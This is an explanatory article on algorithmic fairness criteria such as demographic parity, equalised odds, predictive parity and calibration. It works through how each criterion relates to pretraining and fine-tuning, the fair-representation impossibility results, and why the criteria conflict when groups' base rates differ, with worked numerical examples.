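# Equalised odds and other outcome-based fairness criteria in fine-tuning, and the conflicts among fairness criteria

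## The fairness criteria and the two stages of training

Fairness criteria in machine learning are statistical conditions on the decisions a model makes about people. Each requires some rate to be the same across groups, such as men and women. Lenders, employers and courts use such models to judge who is likely to repay a loan, suit a job or reoffend, and researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for them. The criteria differ mainly in whom they compare. In lending, for example, a criterion may compare all applicants, only those who would repay, or only those the model approves.

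A developer can take a general model, already trained on a large body of text or images, and adapt it to a specific task, such as screening job applicants. The fairness criteria the developer can train for at each stage depend largely on whether anyone has yet recorded the true answers for the task, because several of the best-known criteria cannot be computed without them.

### From a general model to a decision

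In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on broad data, usually with an exercise that needs no human labels. The language model BERT, for example, was mainly trained to fill in words that its developers had hidden in ordinary text. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on labelled data for one task. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) describes the same sequence for image models, where the later task might be to recognise facial attributes.

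Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) and can use the whole labelled dataset. In prompting, a user puts instructions, and perhaps a few labelled examples, into the model's input, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, using data about income, credit and reoffending.

In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) built a screening tool using 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles, each with a short biography and seven competencies such as education and language proficiency. BERT converted each biography into a list of 768 numbers. Such a list is called a representation, written Z, and it holds all the information about the biography that reaches the later layers. A small network combined Z with the competencies to produce a score S between 0 and 1,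 and the 500 applicants with the highest scores made the shortlist. The classifier is the part that turns a representation into a decision, and its yes-or-no answer is the prediction, Ŷ. Peña and colleagues kept BERT frozen and trained only the layers on top, whereas full fine-tuning would also have adjusted BERT's parameters.

The outcome, Y, is the recorded true answer for the task. In the datasets that Li and colleagues used, Y is whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant reoffended, or whether a customer defaulted on a payment. By convention, Y = 1 is called the positive outcome, even when it is unwelcome. If a bank codes default as 1, for example, a positive prediction is unfavourable to the applicant, which regularly confuses readers of fairness papers. In the examples below, 1 means that the applicant is qualified or repays. A group's base rate is the share of its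 members with Y = 1.

None of this exists at pretraining. A large collection of web text has no labels for who did well in a particular job, and the same pretrained model may later serve a bank, a hospital or a recruiter, each with its own outcome Y.

### Five criteria

G is a person's group, either a or b. P(A | B) is the share of people with property B who also have property A.

Demographic parity requires that the model predict positive at the same rate in both groups:

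P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Under statistical parity, also called independence, a firm that shortlists 30% of its male applicants must also shortlist 30% of its female applicants.

Equalised odds compares people who share the same true outcome. Among those with a positive outcome, the share whom the model predicts positive is the true positive rate. Among those with a negative outcome, that share is the false positive rate. Both rates must match across groups:

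P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The general version of equalised odds, called separation, covers scores as well as yes-or-no predictions. It requires that, once the outcome is known, the score give no further information about the group.

Equal opportunity keeps only the y = 1 condition of equalised odds. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, but it doesn't constrain how the model treats people who would default.

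Predictive parity runs in the opposite direction, from the decision to the outcome. Among the people whom the model predicts positive, the same share in each group must turn out positive:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Calibration within groups is the stricter relative of this condition for scores. Of the people who receive a score of 0.7, 70% must have a positive outcome, in group a and in group b alike, and likewise for every other score s:

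P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

Dropping the final "= s" leaves sufficiency, which requires only that a given score mean the same thing in both groups. The two criteria are close. *Classification*, a chapter in the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives a short proof that renaming the score values turns any sufficient score into a calibrated one. The chapter also notes that ordinary training often comes close to satisfying both criteria with no special effort, provided that group membership can be predicted from the model's inputs. In the chapter's example, a standard model fitted to census data on income from California, Texas and Florida was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

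Demographic parity is the only one of the five criteria that does not use Y, the actual outcome. An auditor can check it with only a list of decisions and group memberships. Checking the other four also requires the actual outcomes.

### The case for comparing people with the same outcome

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity as alternatives to demographic parity, which had been the goal of much earlier work. They had two objections to demographic parity, which a small example can illustrate. Groups a and b each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in group a and 20 in group b.

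They first object that demographic parity does not secure fair treatment. An employer could pick 40 qualified people from group a and then choose 40 people from group b at random, of whom, on average, 8 would be qualified and 32 unqualified. The selection rate is 40% in both groups, so the criterion holds, but the employer has treated the qualified members of group b badly. This can happen without ill will, because a model with too little training data on group b may behave in much the same way. *Classification* adds that the carelessly chosen recruits then perform worse on the job, which gives their group a poor track record that it did not earn.

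The other complaint is that demographic parity rules out a perfectly accurate model, which would select exactly the 50 qualified people in group a and the 20 in group b. Any model that selects 50 people from group b must include at least 30 who are unqualified. Hardt and colleagues thought it odd to call a prediction discriminatory when it matches what happened.

Equalised odds always permits the perfect model, whose true positive rate is 1 and false positive rate 0 in both groups. Hardt and colleagues also liked the incentive it creates. A model that predicts well for the majority and badly for everyone else fails the test, so the burden of poor prediction moves from the badly predicted group to the company, which can collect better data. But real models are imperfect, and when base rates differ, even the best achievable predictor will generally have unequal error rates. Enforcing equal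 rates can then mean predicting less well for some group than the data allow.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledged a deeper limit of their criteria, which are "oblivious" in that they depend only on the joint statistics of group, outcome and prediction, and not on how the model reached its decisions. They described two situations. In one, the best score draws on a feature such as the languages a person speaks at home, which is a stand-in for the group and has no direct bearing on the outcome. In the other, it draws on wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects whether people repay. To most people, only the first looks like profiling. Yet they constructed numerical versions of the two in which the statistics of group, outcome and score are identical, so each of the five criteria is either met in both situations or in neither. For this reason they recommended using equalised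 odds to find problems that deserve investigation, and warned against treating it as proof of fairness. They added that the recorded outcome may itself be unreliable or biased.

### A worked example

Suppose a model evaluates the same 200 applicants with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Positive outcome (Y = 1) | 50 | 20 |
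| True positives: positive outcome, selected | 40 | 16 |
| Negative outcome (Y = 0) | 50 | 80 |
| False positives: negative outcome, selected | 10 | 16 |
| Selected in total | 50 | 32 |
| Share of those selected with a positive outcome | 80% | 50% |

Equalised odds holds exactly, so equal opportunity does too. The model is also equally accurate in the two groups, with 80 correct predictions out of 100 in each. Demographic parity fails, because the selection rates are 50% and 32%. Predictive parity fails by more, because 80% of the people selected from group a are qualified, compared with 50% of those selected from group b.

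The arithmetic behind that last difference is simple. If p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, the share of selected people with a positive outcome is

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

This comes to 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%, with p = 0.5, and 0.16 / 0.32, or 50%, with p = 0.2. The same false positive rate produces more false positives in group b because it applies to 80 unqualified people there and only 50 in group a. The rates 0.8 and 0.2 are just an example, and theorems from 2016 onwards show that the criteria conflict more generally.

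Calibration fails in the same way. Suppose the model gives everyone it selects a score of 0.8 and everyone else a score of 0.2. These scores are exactly right for group a, where 40 of the 50 people selected and 10 of the 50 people rejected are qualified. In group b, only 50% of the people selected are qualified, and about 6% of those rejected (4 of 68).

A model trained on biased scores can fail several criteria at once. Peña and colleagues trained one version of their screening tool on scores that deliberately marked women down, then checked its shortlist against the unbiased scores. The tool shortlisted 87.6% of the men who belonged there but only 54.8% of the women. When they trained the same tool on unbiased scores, the figures were 76.8% and 79.6%. The biased shortlist was 69.4% male, so demographic parity failed too, in a dataset where the true scores favour neither sex. Predictive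 parity also failed. The percentages are consistent with a true top 500 of 250 men and 250 women, which means that about 63% of the men on the shortlist deserved their place, compared with about 90% of the women, who had in effect been held to a higher standard.

Few trained models satisfy a criterion exactly, so researchers report a gap. For demographic parity, the gap is the difference in selection rates, which is 18 percentage points in the worked example. For equalised odds, it combines the differences in true positive rates and false positive rates. Li and colleagues average the two differences, while other papers add them or report the larger, so an equalised-odds gap of 0.1 in one paper may not mean the same as a gap of 0.1 in another.

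A single decision can change these figures a lot when a group is small. If the model in the example rejected one more qualified person from group b, that group's true positive rate would fall from 80% to 75%. The same mistake in group a would lower its rate by only two percentage points. For this reason, Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* against comparing a single gap with a fixed limit, and proposes statistical tests that account for each group's size.

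### What training for equalised odds requires

To reduce an equalised-odds gap during training, a developer has to sort the training examples by both outcome and group. The developer needs the outcome, Y, to separate the 40 true positives in group a from the 10 false positives, and the group, G, to separate those 40 from the 16 true positives in group b. Outcome conditioning means comparing groups during training only among people with the same outcome. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) does this with a training procedure that reduces the difference between groups in the model's average error on examples with the same label. Demographic parity requires less information. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues point out in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that it depends only on the unlabelled population, though this has to be the population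 to which the model will apply.

For some tasks Y is already recorded, as when a bank knows which past borrowers repaid, but for others someone has to create it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports a test of whether language models favour résumés they wrote, so the two groups are the model's own résumés and everyone else's. Equal opportunity here means comparing résumés of equal merit. No record of merit existed, so the researchers collected human judgments of which résumé in each pair was better.

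A model may need the group label during training but not afterwards. Hardt and colleagues assume training data that contain inputs, outcomes and groups, but they allow a predictor that uses only the inputs. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, also train on all three and say that giving the predictor the group is "not strictly necessary". *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018) describes a method that uses the group during training and does not require it afterwards, but reports that supplying the group as an input improved both accuracy and fairness. Setting a separate cut-off for each group on a finished model's scores, however, requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made.

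Leaving G out of the training data as well would be a mistake. Peña and colleagues did not include gender among the competencies they fed into their tool, but the tool still learned to score women lower because BERT's representation of the biographies revealed their gender. Without the group labels, a developer could not have measured that gap or trained the tool to reduce it. If the company in the opening example has the labels during fine-tuning, it can train its screening model towards equalised odds and then use it without asking applicants for their group.

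## Theory: which criteria can be guaranteed before the task's outcomes are known

A recruiter, a bank and a hospital that build on one pretrained model may all train classifiers on the same representation Z, and some of them may not care about fairness. Within limits, the developer can still design Z so that every classifier trained on it satisfies demographic parity. The developer can't do this for equalised odds without already having the task's outcomes.

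### One clean representation for every task

The hope of guaranteeing fairness before the task is known goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, would convert each person's data into a representation that hides the person's group but keeps as much other information as possible. Vendors would see only this representation and could train any classifier on it. Zemel and colleagues called the representation "sanitized" and expected it to "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

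Their method describes each person by a set of probabilities over a few prototypes, which are typical points in the data. Training tries to keep enough detail to reconstruct the original data and to predict one task's outcome, while also making each prototype k equally common in both groups:

P(Z = k | G = a) = P(Z = k | G = b)

Suppose 50% of each group falls under prototype 1, 30% under prototype 2 and 20% under prototype 3. A bank that approves applicants under prototypes 1 and 3 approves 70% of each group. Any other rule that uses only the prototype also approves the two groups equally often. This holds whatever the bank is trying to predict, because the argument doesn't use Y.

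The argument also holds approximately when the groups' shares are close but not equal. If group b were split 40%, 30% and 30% instead, the two groups' selection rates under any classifier on Z could differ by at most 10 percentage points. This limit is the total variation distance between the groups, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares.

A developer can only estimate that distance from a sample, and the estimate may be too low. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method that lets the developer set the largest acceptable gap and the acceptable probability of exceeding it. The method trains a representation on part of the data, then trains an adversary, a second model that predicts the group from Z. The adversary approximates the worst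 classifier a vendor could build. If its gap on the held-out data is below the limit by a safe margin, the method releases the representation. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. On three datasets, six earlier methods either exceeded the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less well. The guarantee depends on the adversary being close to the best possible one and on future data coming from the same population.

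### Three kinds of user

Lechner and colleagues examined how far a representation can guarantee fairness before the task's outcomes are known, and judged this "basically a futile effort". Much of their analysis depends on who will use the representation.

A malicious user wants to discriminate, even if that makes the classifier less accurate. To protect people from such a user, the developer must ensure that every possible classifier on Z is fair. An accuracy-driven user ignores fairness and looks for the most accurate classifier, so only the most accurate classifiers on Z need to be fair. A fairness-driven user looks for a classifier that is both fair and reasonably accurate, so at least one such classifier on Z needs to exist. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) earlier described "adversarial" and "indifferent" vendors, who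 correspond to the malicious and accuracy-driven users.

Extra information in Z can help a malicious user discriminate and a fairness-driven user find a fair rule, and it never hinders either. For an accuracy-driven user, Lechner and colleagues showed that adding the same feature can make the resulting classifier fairer or less fair, depending on which other features are present.

They also showed that a developer cannot clean a dataset one feature at a time. In one of their examples, two yes-or-no features each have the value 1 for exactly half of the people in every group, whether their outcomes are positive or negative. Neither feature alone reveals anything about a person's group. But the two features agree for everyone in group a and disagree for everyone in group b, so a malicious user with both can identify the group perfectly.

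### Demographic parity when the population shifts

Zemel and colleagues' argument holds for the population in which the developer compared the groups. Lechner and colleagues proved that it cannot hold for all populations. They showed that for any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer, there is a population in which its demographic-parity gap is as large as one likes (Claim 1).

The classifier selects some people and rejects others, so there must be a kind of person in group a and a kind of person in group b whom it treats differently. In a population made up half of the first kind and half of the second, it selects everyone in one group and no one in the other, so the gap in selection rates is 100 percentage points. The only representation that avoids this problem is a useless one, on which every classifier gives everyone the same answer.

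Less extreme shifts also break parity. Suppose a bank's rule approves 40 of 100 applicants in each group. The bank then opens a branch that doubles the number of group a applicants the rule would approve and leaves the rest of the applicant pool unchanged. With the same representation and the same rule, the bank now approves 80 of 140 applicants from group a, or 57%, compared with 40% from group b.

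Lechner and colleagues argue that such shifts are normal, since the applicants to a university differ between programmes and from year to year. Another of their examples is less convincing because it changes only the sizes of the groups. In it, the training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Demographic parity compares rates calculated within each group, so it still holds as long as each group's applicants resemble its members in the training set.

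### Why equalised odds needs the task's labels

Even in a fixed population, hiding group membership does not guarantee equalised odds. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, call the belief that it does "a common misunderstanding".

Suppose groups a and b each have 100 people, of whom 50 are qualified. Let Z be 1 for the qualified people in group a and the unqualified people in group b, and 0 for everyone else. Half of each group has Z = 1, so knowing Z doesn't help predict a person's group, and every classifier that uses only Z meets demographic parity. But an employer who selects everyone with Z = 1 selects all the qualified people in group a and all the unqualified people in group b. The true positive rates are 1 for group a and 0 for group b, and the false positive rates are 0 and 1, which is the largest possible violation of equalised odds.

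The same construction shows that no useful representation can guarantee equalised odds for every task. For any classifier on Z that selects some people and rejects others in each group, we can keep the same population and define a task whose outcome matches the classifier's answer in group a and is the opposite of its answer in group b. The classifier is then always right about group a and always wrong about group b, which violates equalised odds.

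Lechner and colleagues assert this result in their Corollary 2, including for tasks that share a fixed population, but their proof doesn't cover that case. For a given labelling rule, they choose a new population in which the classifier is unfair, so they prove only that equalised odds can fail when the population shifts. The relabelling argument above proves the fixed-population case. Its task is artificial, because the labels run in opposite directions in the two groups, but a guarantee for every task would have to cover it.

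### Two tasks on one representation

A developer might settle for a guarantee that covers just two ordinary tasks, such as predicting who will do well in a sales job and who will do well in an engineering job. The main theorem in Lechner and colleagues' paper rules this out as well. It concerns two different tasks in the same population, at least one of which has different base rates in the two groups. No representation can satisfy all of these conditions:

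- every classifier on Z meets equalised odds for task 1;
- every classifier on Z meets equalised odds for task 2;
- Z allows a perfectly accurate classifier for each task.

For example, suppose that 100 people in each group qualify as follows.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify for both tasks | 40 | 10 |
| Qualify for task 1 only | 10 | 10 |
| Qualify for task 2 only | 10 | 10 |
| Qualify for neither | 40 | 70 |

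A perfect classifier for task 2 selects 50 people from group a and 20 from group b. When these selections are judged against task 1, the true positive rate is 0.8 in group a, where the classifier selects 40 of the 50 qualified people, and 0.5 in group b, where it selects 10 of the 20. The false positive rate is 0.2 in group a, where it selects 10 of the 50 unqualified people, and 0.125 in group b, where it selects 10 of the 80. A malicious employer hiring for task 1 could therefore use the task 2 classifier to favour qualified people from group a.

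The proof generalises this example. If Z allows both perfect classifiers, each must meet equalised odds when judged against the other task. When the task 2 classifier is judged against task 1, its true positive rates are equal only if the ratio of people who qualify for both tasks to people who qualify for task 1 only is the same in each group. In the example, the ratios are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. Its false positive rates are equal only if the ratio of people who qualify for task 2 only to people who qualify for neither is the same in each group. Swapping the tasks gives two more ratios that must match. Together, these ratios fix the relative sizes of all four rows of the table, so both groups must have the same proportions. Each task would then have the same base rate in both groups, which contradicts the assumption.

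The one exception is when task 2 is the exact reverse of task 1, such as predicting default instead of repayment, so that no one is positive for both tasks or for neither. Lechner and colleagues overlook this exception when they say that cases with empty rows work in the same way. The developer can set Z equal to the outcome of task 1. Z then allows perfect accuracy on both tasks, and every classifier that uses only Z treats people with the same outcome alike, whatever the base rates. The exception has little practical importance, because the two tasks are the same task with the labels swapped.

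### What the developer can guarantee once the outcomes are known

With the outcomes for a task, the developer can aim for a representation in which Z is independent of G given Y. This means that for each outcome y, every value z is equally common in both groups:

P(Z = z | Y = y, G = a) = P(Z = z | Y = y, G = b)

Every classifier on such a representation meets equalised odds for that task. A classifier on Z accepts some values of Z and rejects the rest. Among qualified people, each value is equally common in both groups, so the classifier accepts the same share of each group and the true positive rates match. The false positive rates match by the same reasoning applied to unqualified people. This is Zemel and colleagues' argument applied separately to each outcome, and the guarantee also holds when users are malicious.

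It does require that the classifier not receive G separately. A bank that sees each applicant's group alongside Z can approve everyone in group a and reject everyone in group b.

Real training only approximates this independence, usually through an extra term in the training loss. Madras and colleagues train an adversary to predict the group from Z. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only Z, but for equalised odds it also needs the label Y. They proved that, with Y included, the best possible adversary's score is an upper limit on the equalised-odds gap of any classifier on Z. Luo and colleagues extend their high-confidence test to equalised odds by running it separately on people with positive and negative outcomes, allowing each test half of the total probability of failure. They state that this requires the later task's labels.

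Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, proved that this guarantee need not reduce accuracy more than the fairness criterion itself does, even though it has to cover every classifier. They constructed a separate representation for each of three criteria: demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. The best classifier on each representation is as accurate as the best classifier on the original data that meets the same criterion.

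The construction uses randomness, so two people with identical data may receive different representations. Randomness can improve accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the only deterministic classifiers that meet demographic parity select everyone or no one, and are wrong half the time. A classifier that selects a random half of one group can meet the criterion with an error rate of 37.5%. However, applicants may object to a decision that could change if they applied again. The results also assume that the developer knows the full distribution of inputs, groups and outcomes, but in practice a developer has only a sample.

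### Predictive parity and sufficiency

Even with the right labels, predictive parity cannot be guaranteed for every classifier. Lechner and colleagues prove this by noting that a user can select everyone, whatever the representation. The share of selected people with a positive outcome is then the base rate, which was 50% in group a and 20% in group b in the earlier example of 200 applicants. Predictive parity therefore fails whenever the base rates differ. The same argument applies to sufficiency if a user gives everyone the same score. It seems odd to call a user who selects everyone malicious, so this result may reflect the choice of criterion more than any danger from malicious users. A particular classifier can still meet predictive parity, and a developer who has the outcomes can check whether it does.

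Ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) worked out when this happens in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. For example, if only half of the people in group b with a score of 0.7 turn out positive, lowering their scores would make the model more accurate. Ordinary training therefore pushes the model to make this correction, provided it can recognise group b from its inputs.

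Their theorem puts a number on this. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual share of positive outcomes among people in the same group with that score. The excess loss is the difference between the model's average error and that of an ideal score, which makes the best use of both the inputs and the group. When squared error is the measure of loss,

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

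and the same limit applies to the corresponding gap for sufficiency. An excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees a gap of at most 0.04. With an excess loss of 0.01 the limit is 0.4, which guarantees very little. The limit for a single group also gets weaker as the group gets smaller. Liu and colleagues showed that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case.

The excess loss can stay large either because the model is too simple to approximate the ideal score or because the group matters for the outcome but cannot be inferred from the inputs. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training on census income data and on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, produced scores fairly close to calibrated for many ways of dividing people into groups, even when the group was not an input.

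A model that gives each person the base rate of their group is perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone does not make a model good. Ordinary training also does not help with equalised odds. Liu and colleagues proved that when base rates differ between groups and the outcome is not perfectly predictable, a score close to the ideal one must violate separation (equalised odds) by at least a certain amount. A developer who wants equalised odds therefore has to intervene, which will usually leave the model less well calibrated than it would have been.

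### Which criterion can be targeted at which stage

The table summarises these results. The last column shows whether the developer can protect people against every classifier on Z, including a malicious user's.

| Criterion | Data needed | Stage | Can Z guarantee it for every classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Inputs and groups from the population where the model will apply | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Yes, while the population stays the same |
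| Equalised odds | Inputs, groups and the task's outcomes | Fine-tuning, or pretraining on the same task's labels | Yes, for that task and population |
| Equal opportunity | As for equalised odds, but only for people with a positive outcome | As for equalised odds | Yes, for that task and population |
| Predictive parity | Predictions, groups and the task's outcomes | Fine-tuning, for a particular classifier | No, if base rates differ |
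| Sufficiency and calibration within groups | Inputs and the task's outcomes, plus groups to check the result | Fine-tuning, often as a by-product of accurate training | No, if base rates differ |

### How far the impossibility results reach

The two-task theorem depends heavily on the user being malicious. If Z allows perfect accuracy on both tasks, an employer who just wants the best salespeople will use the perfect classifier for the sales job, which meets equalised odds, as any perfect classifier does. The example is unfair only when the employer fills one job with the classifier for the other. An employer might do this through carelessness as well as malice, but the theorem is not evidence that honest users will generally end up with unfair classifiers.

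It also leaves open what happens when accuracy is imperfect, as it nearly always is. Shen and colleagues studied this case for a fixed population. They used α for the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, and β for how far Z falls short of separating people with positive outcomes from people with negative ones. Both numbers range from 0 to 1, and lower is better. They proved that for each of seven fairness measures, including one for equalised odds,

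gap ≤ C × max(α, β)

where C depends on the measure, the base rates and the sizes of the groups. A developer can therefore promise approximate fairness on an unknown task, provided that Z turns out to predict it well. Shen and colleagues argue that the other tasks matter less, because people are unlikely to deploy a classifier that predicts badly.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the developer can measure α in advance but needs the task's outcomes to measure β. When base rates differ, α and β cannot both be zero. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) lists finding the best representation for a whole family of tasks as an open problem.

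The theorems depend on whether the developer has the right labels, not strictly on whether the model is being pretrained or fine-tuned. In one experiment, Madras and colleagues used income labels from census data to train an encoder, the part of the model that produces Z, against an adversary designed for a particular fairness criterion. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on Z to predict income without any fairness term, so all the work towards equalised odds came before they trained the final classifier. The classifier was still fairer than one trained without an adversary, and at low levels of unfairness, the adversary designed for a given criterion gave the best accuracy.

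Labels for a related task may help too. Madras and colleagues trained another encoder on the health records of over 60,000 patients, using an index of each patient's risk of dying in the next several years as the label. The two groups were patients above and below the age of 70. They then froze the encoder and used it for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for a particular condition. They measured the equalised-odds gap as the sum of the differences between the groups in false positive and false negative rates. The gap was smaller on all ten tasks than it was for models trained directly on the patient data, and the average fell from 0.26 to 0.16, but on one task it fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. These results are encouraging, but they are far from a guarantee that the gap will be small on a new task.

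Even with the right labels, a model that satisfies equalised odds can violate it when the population changes. Lechner and colleagues proved that for any non-constant classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, there is a population in which it badly violates equalised odds. In the earlier example, the model selected 16 of the 20 qualified people in group b, matching the 80% rate in group a. If group b gains 4 more qualified people of the kind the model misses, the same model selects 16 of 24, or 67%.

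Some shifts do not affect equalised odds. If more qualified people from group b apply, but they resemble the earlier qualified applicants, the true and false positive rates stay the same and equalised odds still holds. Selection rates would change, so demographic parity could fail. To tell whether a shift has broken equalised odds, a lender needs outcomes from the new population, and it may have to wait years to learn who repaid.

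## Theory: why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

A lender that knows who repaid past loans can aim for any of the five criteria. But if the groups have different base rates, it is mathematically impossible to satisfy both criteria in most pairs, however good the model or the training method.

### The test-fairness debate of the 1960s and 1970s

Psychologists who studied school and employment tests found these conflicts long before machine-learning researchers did. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the debate to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether tests discriminated against black applicants. T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if one formula for predicting grades from test scores consistently overestimates or underestimates some group's grades. Robert Thorndike and others objected that this ignored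 false positives and false negatives, which can differ between groups when base rates do. In 1971 Thorndike proposed instead that the ratio of people selected to people who could succeed should be the same in each group.

In the same year, Richard Darlington rewrote the two proposals as statements about correlations and showed that they conflict. He asked how strongly a fair test score S may correlate with group membership G. The answer depends on r(G,Y), the correlation between group and outcome, and r(S,Y), the correlation between score and outcome. The last column below assumes that r(G,Y) = 0.2 and r(S,Y) = 0.5.

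| Criterion | Correlation it requires between group and score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's, related to sufficiency | r(G,Y) / r(S,Y) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | r(G,Y) | 0.2 |
| Darlington's third, related to separation | r(G,Y) × r(S,Y) | 0.1 |
| No correlation, related to demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

The criteria related to sufficiency, separation and demographic parity match their modern versions exactly only when the variables are jointly normal. A test has only one correlation with the group, so in this example it can meet only one of the four criteria. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with the group. As the test predicts the outcome less well, Cleary's criterion requires a stronger correlation between the test and the group, while the criterion related to separation requires a weaker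 one.

In *Bias in Selection*, Cole compared selection rules using a hypothetical case in which 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and 31% of the minority and 50% of the majority could succeed. Choosing the applicants with the best predicted performance admits 4.5% of the minority group, and Thorndike's rule admits 13.3%. Cole's own rule, which Hardt and colleagues later named equal opportunity, gives everyone who could succeed the same chance of selection and admits 16.4%. Cole argued that institutions would lose little by using it. Across five hypothetical cases, the two largest drops in the expected success rate of those selected were from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%.

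In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered the criteria now called equalised odds and sufficiency, and recommended neither. Part of their reasoning was that equalised odds required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is wrong, and the earlier example of 200 applicants meets equalised odds with base rates of 50% and 20%. Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to weigh the good and bad consequences of each decision openly instead of looking for a statistical definition of fairness. Research on such definitions largely stopped after 1976, and Cole wrote in 2001 that the field had never found a clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

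### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Suppose a model meets equalised odds, so that both groups share one TPR and one FPR. In a group with base rate p, the people it selects are either qualified or unqualified. Adding the two kinds together, which is the law of total probability, gives

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting group b's selection rate from group a's removes the first FPR:

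difference in selection rates = (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR)

In the example of 200 applicants, the base rates differ by 0.3 and TPR and FPR differ by 0.6, so the selection rates differ by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. If the base rates differ, a model that satisfies equalised odds can meet this requirement only if its TPR equals its FPR. It then selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so its prediction is unrelated to the outcome. Applying the same argument at every possible cut-off shows that a score must also be unrelated to the outcome.

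*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an example of such a useless model. A bank has mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 33% would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 10% would. In both groups, its model preselects 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not. Equalised odds and demographic parity both hold, but the model does no better than drawing names at random.

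The proof requires a yes-or-no outcome. With three outcomes, a useful model can meet both criteria. Suppose that 40% of group a default, 20% pay late and 40% pay on time, while the shares in group b are 30%, 40% and 30%. If a lender approves none of the people who would default, half of those who would pay late and all of those who would pay on time, it approves 50% of each group, because group a's larger share of defaults offsets its larger share of on-time payments.

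*Classification* already includes a proof of the incompatibility. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, add a graphical treatment and a practical recommendation. They observe that many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because it requires no outcome data. They recommend examining base rates before relying on parity, since enforcing it on groups with different base rates rules out equalised odds for any useful model. This advice is sensible but hard to follow where parity is most attractive, because an auditor without outcome data can't calculate the base rates either, and would need at least a sample of reliable outcomes from each group.

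### Equalised odds and predictive parity

The share that predictive parity compares is called the positive predictive value (PPV). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) links PPV to the error rates and the base rate through an identity that rearranges the earlier formula for PPV.

In that formula, true positives make up p × TPR of a group and false positives (1 − p) × FPR, so the ratio of false to true positives is

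[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR]

But a share PPV of the selected people are true positives and the remaining 1 − PPV are false positives, so the ratio is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The first factor is the odds of a positive outcome, which are 1 in group a and 0.25 in group b. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, the false positive rate must be four times as high in group a as in group b.

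In the example, the model had a PPV of 80% in group a but only 50% in group b. Suppose the employer improves the model for group b until its PPV reaches 80% too, while keeping the true positive rate at 0.8. Group b's false positive rate must then be

0.25 × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05

The model still selects 16 of the 20 qualified applicants from group b, but it can now select only 4 of the 80 unqualified ones instead of 16. An unqualified applicant still has a 20% chance of selection in group a, compared with 5% in group b, so the model violates equalised odds even though it now satisfies predictive parity.

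Other ways of equalising PPV are no better. If the employer keeps the false positive rate at 0.2 in group b, that group's PPV can't exceed 56%, even if the model finds all 20 qualified people. The employer could instead lower group a's PPV to 50% by selecting 40 unqualified people along with the 40 qualified ones, but the model would then be useless for group a.

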